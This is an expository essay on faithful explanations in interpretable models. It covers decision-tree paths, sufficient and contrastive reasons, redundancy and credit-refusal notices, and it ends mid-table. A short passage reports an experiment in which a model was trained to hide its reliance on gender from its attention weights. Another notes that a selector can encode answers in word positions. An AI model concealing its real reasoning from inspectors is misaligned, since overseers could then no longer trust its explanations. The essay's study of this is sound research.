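# Whether decision trees and argumentation frameworks give faithful explanations by construction, and the limits of that guarantee

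## What makes an explanation faithful

An explanation of a model's output is faithful to the degree that it reports how the model actually reached that output. Decision trees and argumentation frameworks seem to provide such explanations automatically. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, with each result determining the next test, until the input reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. An argumentation framework, as *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) defines it, is a directed graph whose nodes are arguments and whose edges show which argument attacks which. A rule of acceptance then determines which arguments are accepted. With either model, a person can read the explanation directly from the computation that produced the answer. Researchers therefore often call the explanation faithful by construction, meaning that nobody needs to check separately whether it matches the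 model.

Suppose a bank's scoring system refuses an applicant a loan because her car is too old. If the bank told her the reason was low income, she would probably believe it, since income plainly affects repayment, even though the system never scored her income. The true reason, the age of her car, would puzzle her.

In the United States, only the puzzling letter is lawful. Lenders there must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender must disclose such a reason even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with creditworthiness; the Bureau's example is "age of automobile". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*,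 note that the Bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and amended the underlying regulation in 2026, but neither change affected this requirement. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of the more informative "too short a period of residence". A letter can therefore be faithful in everything it contains and still leave out most of the computation.

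### Faithful and merely convincing

The usual definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives an extreme example of each case. A printout of every number inside a neural network would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation that just repeated which features the audience said they would have used would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

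Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, and they imagine a judge relying on one when weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. There is evidence that people can create such explanations deliberately. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment on attention weights, the numbers some networks use to weight the words of a text. People often treat these weights as a guide to which words mattered. The experimenters trained a model to put almost no weight on "he" and "she" while its predictions still depended on gender. Anyone who inspected the weights would have thought the model free of gender bias.

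An odd explanation can still be faithful. If an explanation lists "the" and "a" as the words that led a model to classify a film review as positive, the explanation may be unfaithful, or the model may really depend on those words because of some accident in its training data.

Usefulness is also a poor guide to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the system than without it, because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but none of the highlights would accurately describe what the model did.

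Faithfulness is also separate from accuracy, which concerns whether the model's outputs are correct. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction has to reproduce whatever went wrong, so Jacovi and Goldberg reject any test that scores explanations against the right answers. They reject human judgement of an explanation's quality too, arguing that people who could judge it would already understand the model and not need an explanation. That argument is persuasive for large neural networks but much less so for a small decision tree, where anyone can trace the input through the tree and check the explanation.

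Faithfulness also does not make a decision fair. If a lender refuses an applicant because of her race, a faithful letter reveals that reason, but the refusal is still unjust. According to Shanklin and colleagues, American legislators wanted notices of refusal partly because they thought creditors who had to explain themselves would be less likely to discriminate, and that deterrent fails if the creditor can give an innocuous reason instead.

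### Explaining afterwards, or not needing to

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished two things people meant when they called a model interpretable. The model may be transparent to humans, or a separate method may produce a post-hoc explanation after the model exists. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a post-hoc method that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for explaining loan refusals. It starts from the profile of an approved applicant and switches the factors, one at a time, to the refused applicant's values. It repeats this in every possible order and averages each factor's effect on the score. It then reports the factors with the largest averages, although the scoring model itself never computes these averages.

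The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) says the common weakness of post-hoc methods is that they depend on auxiliary approximations instead of the model's own computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) says each of these methods can in principle succeed, but nothing guarantees it, because ordinary training does not prepare a model to support the explanation.

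*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for using models that serve as their own explanations instead of explaining black boxes. One example predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, and the entire model consists of three rules. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary system with more than 130 factors that American courts use.

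Her argument against post-hoc explanation supposes that someone builds a second, simpler model to explain a black box, meaning a model that is too complicated for people to follow or that its owner keeps secret. If the second model were completely faithful to what the black box computes, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong on some inputs. If the two models agree 90% of the time, for example, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

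This argument applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. The letter about the car explains one refusal, and it can be exactly right about that refusal without predicting any other. The "must" is also a little too strong, because a needlessly complicated program can compute a simple function, and then an exact and simple substitute exists. Rudin allows for this, and says that the original would then count as interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) later made the point more practically, saying that the approximation must be imperfect, or one would throw out the black box and use the explanation. That is good advice about which model to use, but it does not show that every post-hoc explanation must be wrong.

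Rudin's further point seems to me stronger than the one she is famous for, if only because it survives perfect agreement.

Two models can give nearly identical outputs from different features, so matching outputs don't show that the models use the same features. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race was one of the model's terms, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race could imitate one that uses only age and criminal history. Because COMPAS is secret, she can say only that it may well not depend on race beyond those correlations.

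### What the tests take for granted

Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition of faithfulness. They found many tests for it, which rest on three assumptions. They describe these assumptions but do not endorse them.

The Model Assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. On this view, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs. An explanation that is itself a model is also unfaithful if its outputs differ from the original model's. Researchers call the rate at which the two models' outputs agree fidelity. Lyu and colleagues reject the assumption with a counterexample. Different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list by different steps, and it would be strange to demand one explanation for all of them. Likewise, two decision trees can agree on every input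 and still apply different tests.

Under the Prediction Assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so explanations of similar cases should be similar too. Decision trees fit this assumption badly, because two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar may fall on opposite sides of a threshold, go through different tests and both be refused. Explanations that accurately report those tests will also differ.

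The Linearity Assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Erasure tests rely on this assumption. In these tests, the experimenter deletes the supposedly important features and looks for a change in the output. Of the two common versions, comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the chosen features are removed, and sufficiency measures how much of the score remains when only those features are kept. Suppose a bank imposes a penalty if either of two factors is adverse, and both are adverse. An explanation that cites only one of them does well on sufficiency, because that factor alone keeps the penalty in place, but badly on comprehensiveness, because removing it changes nothing.

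Shanklin and colleagues prove that such measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute the disagreement to ambiguity in the explanations. A bare list of features might mean that the prediction depends on them or that they suffice for it, and there is no definite claim to test until someone specifies which. The choice can matter to a credit applicant. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the score for default risk by 4, but only when both are present, while missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Wells Fargo method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a letter limited to two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the unlisted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones.

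### "Inherently interpretable" as a claim to check

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that when a model is called inherently interpretable, meaning that it explains itself, that claim must still be verified. Their example is attention, which researchers treated as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on it. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) repeats the warning for deep learning, but uses the decision tree as its example of a model whose decision process a person can follow directly.

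In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined models with two components, a selector that picks out some words of a text and a predictor that classifies the text from those words alone. The selected words are faithful in a provable sense, since the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector could first determine an answer and then encode it in the positions of the words, regardless of their meaning. To test for this, the researchers trained another classifier to predict the model's output from the positions alone. For one model on film reviews, it was correct 69% of the time, against 50% for chance, though for some other combinations of model and dataset it was barely better than chance. They note that this does not prove that the predictor used the signal, but it does show that the design does not rule it out. A reader who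 takes the highlighted words as the model's evidence may therefore be mistaken, even though the predictor saw only those words.

In their earlier paper, Jacovi and Goldberg had already concluded that strict faithfulness is a "unicorn". They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and that this loss will be noticeable on some inputs. Critics can therefore always find a counterexample, and finding one more teaches little. Jacovi and Goldberg instead call for a graded notion of faithfulness, under which an explanation method might be faithful enough for some models, tasks or regions of the input but not others.

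Rudin and those who favor a graded view of faithfulness agree that approximations lose something. She concludes that one should stop approximating, while they conclude that one should measure the loss. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) criticizes both those who design models to be explainable and those who explain them afterwards for having at times taken faithfulness for granted. Decision trees are an awkward case for the graded view because the full list of tests on an input's path is an exact record of what the tree did, though that record may not answer the question someone is asking.

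### Faithful to what?

An explanation may be faithful to any of four things, and people who disagree about faithfulness often have different ones in mind.

An explanation may be faithful to the model's computation, meaning the steps the model took on this input, or to its function, meaning which output it gives for every possible input. "The system tested the age of the car, found it above the limit, and refused" is a claim about the computation. "With a car this old, the system would have refused the application at any income" is a claim about the function, and checking it requires considering applications that nobody has made. Different sorting algorithms compute the same function through different steps, which is why Lyu and colleagues could use them to argue against the Model Assumption.

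The target of an explanation may also be another model. Suppose a bank makes decisions with a neural network, and an analyst builds a decision tree to imitate it. A path through the tree shows exactly how the tree reached its output, but it may poorly describe how the network reached the decision that the applicant wants explained.

Finally, an explanation can be faithful to a model without being true of the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who train an accurate model of some phenomenon, obtain a faithful explanation of the model, and infer how the phenomenon works. The scientists can check the model's predictions against what happens and the explanation against the model, but neither check tests the mechanism behind the phenomenon. The inference therefore fails even when both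 checks come out perfect, because a model can track outcomes through correlations that play no part in causing them. Oh and Jin allow that the explanation may suggest a hypothesis, which then needs support from independent theory or experiment. They write about post-hoc explanations of opaque models, but the argument applies equally to a readable decision tree. The applicant with the old car can learn from a faithful letter why her application was rejected, but she would need evidence about borrowers to find out whether old cars have anything to do with unpaid loans.

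## How a decision tree's path explains its prediction

A decision tree's nodes are its tests and leaves, and every prediction starts at the same node, the root. Each test examines one feature of the input, and each branch leaving the test stands for a possible result, such as "income up to 30,000" or "income above 30,000". *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) uses a definition in which exactly one branch leads into every node except the root, and every possible value of a feature fits exactly one of the branches leaving a test of that feature.

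Every input therefore follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. The path explanation is the list of test results along that path. Some trees, such as those in *ReasonX* (2026), store an estimated probability for every class at each leaf and predict the most probable class. What follows applies to these trees too, because all inputs that reach the same leaf get the same probabilities.

### Three warning flags

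Suppose a bank checks each loan application for three warning flags. It sends applications with at least one flag for review and automatically approves the rest. One tree for this policy tests for flag 1 at the root. If the application has flag 1, it goes straight to a leaf marked "review". Otherwise, the tree tests for flag 2 and, if that is also absent, flag 3. Only an application with none of the flags reaches the leaf marked "approve".

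Applicant A has only flag 3. Her path is "no flag 1, no flag 2, flag 3", and it ends in a review. Applicant B has flags 1 and 3. His path is just "flag 1", which also ends in a review.

The tree never tests B for flag 3, so a letter that gave flag 3 as a reason for his review would misreport the computation, even though he does have the flag. B might still want to know about flag 3, because if he cleared up flag 1 and reapplied, the tree would test for flag 3 and send him for review again. His path doesn't show this, and the bank could find out only by running the altered application through the tree.

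Paths often leave features out in this way. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, reads several paths off a tree with 15 nodes and five yes-or-no features. When all five features are "no", the input reaches a leaf after three tests, so the path lists only the three features tested. The other two could take any values without changing the prediction.

### Why the conditions on a path are enough

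A path records what the tree did with one input, and it also shows what the tree would do with others. Any input that meets all the conditions on the path gets the same prediction, whatever its other features are.

Let T(x) be the tree's prediction for the applicant x, and let c₁ to cₖ be the conditions on the applicant's path. Then T(y) = T(x) for every input y that satisfies c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₖ. Both inputs start at the root. Since y meets the first condition and only one branch fits any given value, y takes the same branch as x and reaches the same second node. The same reasoning applies at each later node, so after k steps both inputs are at the same leaf, which holds one prediction. Features that are not on the path cannot affect this result, because the tree does not test them on the way to the leaf.

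A set of feature values is a sufficient reason if it fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. For B, having flag 1 is a sufficient reason for review, and it covers four combinations of flags, since he could have or lack each of the other two. A's path tests all three flags, so it covers only her own combination. The guarantee holds for both paths, but B's describes the bank's policy much more generally than A's.

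Conversely, an input that fails one of the conditions leaves the path at that test and can't rejoin it, because only one branch leads into each node. The conditions therefore describe exactly the inputs that reach this leaf. Other inputs can get the same prediction, because several leaves can hold the same class, as three do in the bank's tree.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, call the conditions on the path the "direct reason" for a prediction. They give two reasons to regard trees as interpretable: trees are transparent, because each node has a meaning, and locally explainable, because by construction every input follows a single path to its label. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, note that people have treated the path as the explanation for at least two decades.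 They dispute whether paths are short enough to deserve their reputation for interpretability, since a path can include conditions that the prediction does not need. A path with extra conditions is still a sufficient explanation.

The proof holds regardless of where the tree came from, whether a bank manager drew it by hand or a program grew it from badly corrupted records. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) makes the general point that a model can be inherently explainable but wrong.

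When features are numerical, the conditions on a path define a region of possible inputs. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) represents the explanation as a lower and an upper bound for each feature, and counts a feature as part of the explanation only if at least one of its bounds is finite. For example, the bounds reduce the path "income at most 50,000, age above 25, income at most 30,000" to "income at most 30,000, age above 25". Both versions pick out the same applicants, so both are sufficient. The shorter version is still faithful to the tree's function, but it loses part of the record of the computation, because it no longer shows that the tree tested income twice and tested age in between.

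### One path and the whole tree

The guarantee described so far is local, covering one path and the inputs that follow it. A tree also has a global guarantee. If each path is written as a rule, the rules together describe the tree's behaviour completely, and exactly one rule applies to each input. The bank's tree has four rules, which divide the eight possible combinations of flags among them.

| Conditions on the path | Prediction | Combinations of flags covered |
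|---|---|---|
| Flag 1 | Review | 4 |
| No flag 1, flag 2 | Review | 2 |
| No flag 1, no flag 2, flag 3 | Review | 1 |
| No flag 1, no flag 2, no flag 3 | Approve | 1 |

Joining the three "review" rows with "or" gives a formula that is true for exactly the applications the bank reviews. Audemard and colleagues note that this kind of conversion takes time proportional to the size of the tree, so nobody has to search for the rules or estimate them.

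Merry and colleagues explain why knowing all the rules might not be enough to understand some other kinds of model. In their example, one part of a model computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. A person who understands both parts still doesn't know whether the model adds or multiplies the two risks. They conclude that the way the parts combine needs its own explanation. For a tree, that explanation is very short, because only the path an input follows contributes to its prediction.

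A reader may have to read far more to use the global guarantee than the local one. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) measures a tree's overall complexity partly by its number of leaves, which equals its number of rules. The tree's depth is the largest number of tests that any single prediction can need. A balanced tree with 10,000 leaves and two branches at each test has paths of only 13 or 14 tests. An applicant could read her own path in a minute but would be unlikely to read the other 9,999.

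In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) recalled a project from the late 1970s on delays in criminal cases. He grew a large decision tree from Colorado court records to predict the time between arraignment and sentencing, then showed the whole tree to the state's judges on an overhead projector and explained it. One test separated District N, where delays were longer, from the rest. On the way out, he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." Breiman gave trees an "A+" for interpretability.

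The judge understood the tree but then inferred more than it showed. The split showed that, among the cases that reached that node, those from District N took longer. Slow officials would explain that, but so would a shortage of courtrooms or a run of complicated cases.

Breiman gave trees only a "B" for prediction. Random forests made fewer errors than single trees on all ten datasets where he compared them. On letter recognition, the error rate was 3.4% for the forest and 12.4% for the single tree, but on diabetes the rates were close, at 24.2% and 25.3%. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that Breiman was grading CART, the 1984 method he had helped to invent, rather than decision trees in general. CART picks its tests by rules of thumb and does not optimise the tree as a whole. Rudin says that modern computers can find small, accurate trees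 within seconds or minutes, and that a poor CART tree does not rule out a good tree. This seems logically right, but it leaves open how much accuracy a better tree would recover on a given problem.

A random forest gets its accuracy by growing perhaps 50 or 100 trees and letting them vote. Breiman graded it "F" for interpretability, even though it consists only of trees. Each path still guarantees its own tree's prediction, but that prediction is now only one vote among many. To guarantee the forest's output, an explanation would have to combine conditions from enough paths to determine the result of the vote.

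### Rules that depend on other rules

Comparing trees with other models made of readable rules shows which property lets a tree's path explain its prediction. A decision list, for example, is an ordered set of rules. Marques-Silva says that a rule "fires" when its condition is true and the conditions of all earlier rules are false.

Suppose the bank replaced its policy with an ordered list of rules. The first rule approves any long-standing customer, the second sends anyone with flag 3 for review, and the last approves everyone else. Applicant A is new to the bank and has flag 3, so the second rule fires. The explanation for her review must include both facts, because a long-standing customer with the same flag would be approved. Quoting only the second rule would leave out the condition that she is not a long-standing customer, which comes from the first rule, even though that rule did not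 fire.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show the same thing with a list of six rules and a default, using six yes-or-no features. In their example, features 2, 4 and 6 are "yes" and the rest are "no". The second rule predicts class 0 when features 2, 4 and 6 are all "yes", so it fires. But if features 1 and 3 both change to "yes", the first rule fires instead and the prediction becomes class 1, even though features 2, 4 and 6 have not changed.

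They also describe how to repair the explanation by hand, which involves starting with the features in the rule that fired and adding, for each earlier rule that predicts a different class, a feature whose value stopped that rule from firing. In their example this adds feature 1, and the resulting set is sufficient. So a decision list can also provide a guaranteed explanation, as long as the explanation includes the features that stopped those earlier rules from firing.

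A tree doesn't need this repair. A's path in the original tree already lists "no flag 1" and "no flag 2" before flag 3. Those two conditions happen not to affect the outcome under the bank's original policy, but a path includes them anyway, which is why its conditions are always enough.

A decision set is an unordered collection of rules. Two rules for different classes can fire on the same input, even though each rule seems to stand by itself in a way that rules in a list don't. For example, if one rule sends everyone with flag 3 for review and another approves every long-standing customer, a long-standing customer with flag 3 meets both conditions. The software then needs an extra method to break the tie, and a customer who receives one rule as her explanation could point to the other, which fits her equally well.

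In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (ECML PKDD 2025), Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva measured how often rules can conflict in this way. They trained decision sets on public datasets with existing tools, Orange and Boomer. For every pair of rules that predicted different classes, they used a logic solver to check whether any possible input could meet both rules' conditions. They first ruled out incoherent inputs, such as a length both equal to 17 and greater than 30.

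On average, about 50% of these pairs could fire together in the sets from Orange and about 99% in the sets from Boomer, compared with zero in a decision tree, by definition. The researchers trained 127 sets with Orange and 180 with Boomer, but the averages leave out 12 Orange sets and 16 Boomer sets because the analysis ran past its one-hour limit.

The Boomer result is less alarming than it looks. Boomer uses boosting, which combines many weak rules into one strong predictor, so its rules overlap by design. The percentages also count pairs of rules that could conflict on some possible input. They don't measure how many real cases meet conflicting rules, and that number may be much smaller. Still, a path's guarantee covers every possible input, so a single overlap breaks it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev make a related criticism of earlier work on decision sets, which checked for overlaps only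 among cases in the dataset and so could miss conflicts on new ones.

Siala and colleagues also prove that if a rule fires, and no rule for a different class can ever fire alongside it, then the features in that rule are sufficient for the prediction. The proof is nearly the same as the one for trees. Any input that meets the conditions fires the rule, and no competing rule can fire with it. The guarantee therefore requires only that meeting the conditions in the explanation excludes every other prediction, which is possible without a tree. A tree's branches ensure this, so no checking is needed, but the owner of a decision set has to look for conflicts between its rules.

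### The tree on paper and the tree in use

The proof applies to the tree that produced the prediction. An applicant or auditor usually sees a drawing or printout of that tree, and small differences between the copy and the original can lead to a wrong explanation.

Rounding is the easiest difference to overlook. If the software compares a debt ratio with a threshold of 0.347 but the chart prints 0.35, an applicant with a ratio of 0.348 is above the real threshold and below the printed one. Anyone who traces her application on the chart will follow the wrong branch and may reach a leaf with a different prediction.

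If the bank prunes only the published version of its tree, cutting off branches to simplify it, the tree in use may apply further tests where the published tree has a leaf. Two applicants can then meet the same published conditions and get different decisions, so those conditions are not sufficient for the decision.

Software also often transforms the data before the tree receives it. If it replaces each applicant's income with her rank among that month's applicants, a path that includes "top half for income" is correct about her rank but guarantees nothing about her income in dollars, because the same salary could fall in the top half in March and the bottom half in April. An explanation in the original units has to include the transformation, and it holds only if the bank applies the same transformation to everyone.

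The proof can fail when a value is missing, because it assumed that every value fits exactly one branch. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev list the completeness of the branches among the common assumptions about trees that usually go unstated. A blank fits neither "flag 2" nor "no flag 2", so the software might fill in the more common value or send all blanks down a default branch. If the bank had no record of flag 2 for A and the software filled in "no", her path would still include "no flag 2", but only because the software had assumed it. A faithful explanation would include that assumption, and she might then be able to supply the missing record.

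The bank's decision may also involve a step after the leaf. A leaf might give a 30% probability of default, so the tree predicts "will repay", but the bank sends every application above 20% for review. The path still guarantees the outcome if the cut-off is the same for everyone, because the tree gives every applicant at that leaf the same probability. If a loan officer can override the result, the path explains only the tree's recommendation, and the applicant also needs the officer's reasons.

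## Why a path can include conditions the prediction does not need

Applicant A's path through the bank's tree is "no flag 1, no flag 2, flag 3", but flag 3 alone would have been enough to send her application for review. The path includes the other two conditions because the tree checks flags in the same order for every applicant, and flags 1 and 2 come before flag 3.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

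A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the prediction T(x) if T(y) = T(x) for every input y that matches x on the features in S. The set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Researchers who approach explanation through logic call a minimal sufficient reason an abductive explanation (AXp), and Izza and colleagues describe it as an answer to "Why?".

A contrastive explanation (CXp) explains why an input x did not get a different prediction. It is a minimal set C of features such that changing the values of only those features in x can change the prediction.

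For A, {flag 3} is sufficient, because an application with flag 3 goes for review whatever the other two flags are. The empty set is not sufficient, because the bank approves an application with no flags, so {flag 3} is minimal. It is also her only contrastive explanation, since clearing flag 3 would get her approved and changing only the other two flags would not.

With these definitions, applicant B also learns about flag 3, which his path left out. Each flag alone is a minimal sufficient reason for his review. His contrastive explanation is both flags together, so clearing only one would not prevent the review. The table adds an applicant C, who has no flags.

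| Applicant | Path | Minimal sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (flag 3) | No flag 1, no flag 2, flag 3 | {3} | {3} |
| B (flags 1 and 3) | Flag 1 | {1} and {3} | {1, 3} |
| C (no flags) | No flag 1, no flag 2, no flag 3 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2} and {3} |

The last two columns determine each other. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. If it missed one, changing the features in that contrastive explanation could change the prediction while every feature in the reason stayed fixed, so the reason would not be sufficient. The minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every minimal sufficient reason.

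This relation is useful because contrastive explanations are easy to list for a tree. The prediction changes only if the input reaches a leaf with a different class, and each such leaf requires particular features to change, so there is at most one contrastive explanation per leaf. The number of minimal sufficient reasons, however, can grow exponentially.

When features are numerical, an explanation also has to specify which values it covers. Izza and colleagues discuss a published tree that predicts reoffending from a person's age, prior offences and juvenile crimes. For a 25-year-old with two priors, age and priors are enough to determine the prediction. An explanation that used these exact values would cover only 25-year-olds with two priors. If it takes its ranges from the path, it covers anyone up to 25 with two or three priors. This is still narrower than necessary, because anyone up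 to 25 with two or more priors gets the same prediction. Izza and colleagues left the search for wider ranges to later work.

### Why some trees must have redundant paths

Izza and colleagues call a path redundant if it tests a feature that the prediction does not need. They consider trees that get every input right and never test a feature whose value an earlier test has settled. They prove that for some functions, every such tree has a redundant path. Their example is the bank's policy with any number of flags, m, where the answer is "review" if at least one flag is present.

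Whichever flag the root tests, a "yes" determines the prediction, so that branch ends in a leaf. A "no" leaves the same problem with one fewer flag, so each later test also has one branch that ends and one that continues, until the last flag. The tree is therefore a single chain, whatever the order of the flags. One leaf at the bottom covers applications that have the last flag and none of the others. Its path has m conditions, but the last flag alone is sufficient for the prediction.

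With 50 flags, one applicant would get a list of 50 conditions when one would be enough to determine the prediction. The bank could put her flag at the root, but then another applicant would get the long path.

The proof shows that such a path exists, but not how often inputs follow it. Only one of the 2ᵐ possible combinations of flags reaches that leaf, which is one in eight for the bank's tree and about one in a million with 20 flags. But real applicants may reach it much more often. If flags are rare, most applicants with any flag have just one, and those whose flag comes late in the order get long paths.

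### Which trees have no redundancy

A tree is free of redundancy if and only if the conditions on each of its paths form a minimal sufficient reason. Two of the four paths in the bank's tree include redundant conditions. On the path "no flag 1, flag 2", flag 2 alone is sufficient for the prediction, and on A's path, flag 3 alone is sufficient. The path "flag 1" and the path to approval have no redundant conditions.

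Suppose the bank instead reviewed new customers who have flag 2 and existing customers who have flag 3. A tree for this policy would test whether the customer is new and then test for one flag. Each of its four paths would have two conditions, and the prediction would need both. For example, flag 2 alone does not guarantee a review, because the bank approves an existing customer who has flag 2 but not flag 3.

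Izza and colleagues restate the condition to say that a tree has no redundancy when it corresponds to a set of formulas, one for each class, from which nothing can be removed. Such formulas can represent only a limited range of functions, so they conclude that a tree without redundancy is extremely unlikely in practice. That is a little too strong, because their own experiments produced a tree with 61 paths and no redundancy for the pendigits dataset.

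### Removing the conditions that are not needed

A path can be reduced to a minimal sufficient reason by a procedure that starts with all the features on the path fixed at their values, then frees them one at a time. After freeing a feature, the procedure searches the tree from the root for a leaf with a different class. The search follows only the branch that agrees with the path when a node tests a fixed feature, and every branch when it tests a free one. If the search finds such a leaf, the feature was needed, so the procedure fixes it again. Otherwise the feature stays free.

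For A, the procedure might free flag 1 first. The only "approve" leaf requires flag 3 to be absent, but flag 3 is still fixed as present, so the search fails and flag 1 stays free. The same happens with flag 2. When the procedure frees flag 3, the search reaches "approve", so flag 3 has to stay in the explanation, and the result is {flag 3}.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) works through a case in which freeing a feature opens up a new part of the tree. The function is true when features 1 and 2 are both "yes" or when features 3 and 4 are both "yes". On the path in question, feature 2 is "no" and the others are "yes". Freeing feature 1 lets the search enter the other half of the tree, which has two leaves with the opposite class. One requires feature 3 to be "no" and the other requires feature 4 to be "no", so neither can be reached while both features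 stay "yes". Features 1 and 2 can therefore be dropped, leaving features 3 and 4 as the explanation.

The search is correct because every leaf it can reach corresponds to a real counterexample, an input that keeps the fixed values and sets the free features as that leaf requires. One pass through the features is enough because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so a feature that is needed while many others are fixed is still needed after the procedure frees some of them.

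There is one search per feature, and each search visits each node at most once, so the running time grows at most with the number of nodes times the number of features. For a tree with 509 nodes and 12 features, that is at most about 6,000 node visits. Checking every possible input would take exponentially more steps as the number of features grows.

The order in which the procedure frees features can change the result. For B, if it started from all three flags instead of only the one on his path, freeing flag 1 first would leave {flag 3}, and freeing flag 3 first would leave {flag 1}. Both answers are correct. In one of the larger trees that Izza and colleagues examined, a path of ten tests had 39 minimal sufficient reasons with between two and four features each, so a minimal reason is not always a smallest one.

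### How much redundancy trees have

In their 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two programs and checked every path for redundant conditions. One program, Interpretable AI, is designed to produce readable trees, which the researchers limited to a depth of six. The other, ITI, pruned its trees but had no depth limit. On average, 32.1% of paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees had at least one redundant condition.

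These averages count every path equally, but some paths cover far more inputs than others. Redundant paths covered an average of 20.1% of all possible inputs for Interpretable AI and 37.7% for ITI, and in the worst trees they covered 89% and 98%. Possible inputs include combinations of values that no real case has, so none of these figures measures the share of real people who would receive a redundant explanation.

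Removing redundant conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds per Interpretable AI tree, compared with an average of 70 seconds to train each tree. For ITI trees, removal took an average of 0.29 seconds and at most 5.4 seconds.

Better training doesn't solve the problem, because even an optimal tree can have many redundant paths. In their 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues checked published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, two programs that search for small trees and can prove that the result is optimal. Between 55% and 75% of the paths in each tree were redundant. This range comes from only four trees with five to nine paths each, which is too few to show how often redundancy occurs in optimal trees generally.

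The worst path in those four trees was in the one for tic-tac-toe. It tested whether "x" occupied each of five squares, but the results for two of them, the top right and bottom right, were enough to fix the prediction. The other three tests (60%) were redundant.

The researchers also checked 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, and every one had at least one redundant path. Even in the first figure of the 1984 book that introduced CART, two of the four paths were redundant.

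The gap looks much larger on datasets that need deep trees. Izza and colleagues report that redundant features sometimes outnumber needed ones by more than seven to one. The most extreme path they list has a length of 40 and a minimal reason of five features, which would leave 35 redundant features, a ratio of exactly seven to one.

But the lengths appear to count tests, and these trees can test the same feature several times. One path listed for the "adult" dataset has a length of 16, although the 2020 paper gives that dataset only 12 features. The path's minimal reason has eight features, so at most four features can be redundant, even though the difference in length is eight. A reader of the path would still face all 16 conditions, but some of the reduction comes from merging repeated tests into one range per feature, which doesn't require finding any feature irrelevant.

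### How hard it is to explain other models

Freeing features one at a time works for any model in principle, because adding features to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. A tree differs from other models because it is easy to check at each step whether the remaining features are still sufficient.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing models by how hard it is to answer questions about their predictions, and does so for linear models, neural networks and a class of diagrams that includes decision trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to ensembles, which are models such as random forests that combine the votes of many simpler models.

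In the table, "polynomial" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a polynomial method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most researchers believe none exists. Researchers believe Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still. #P-complete problems are hard counting problems.

| Question about one prediction | Decision tree | Linear model | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
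|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
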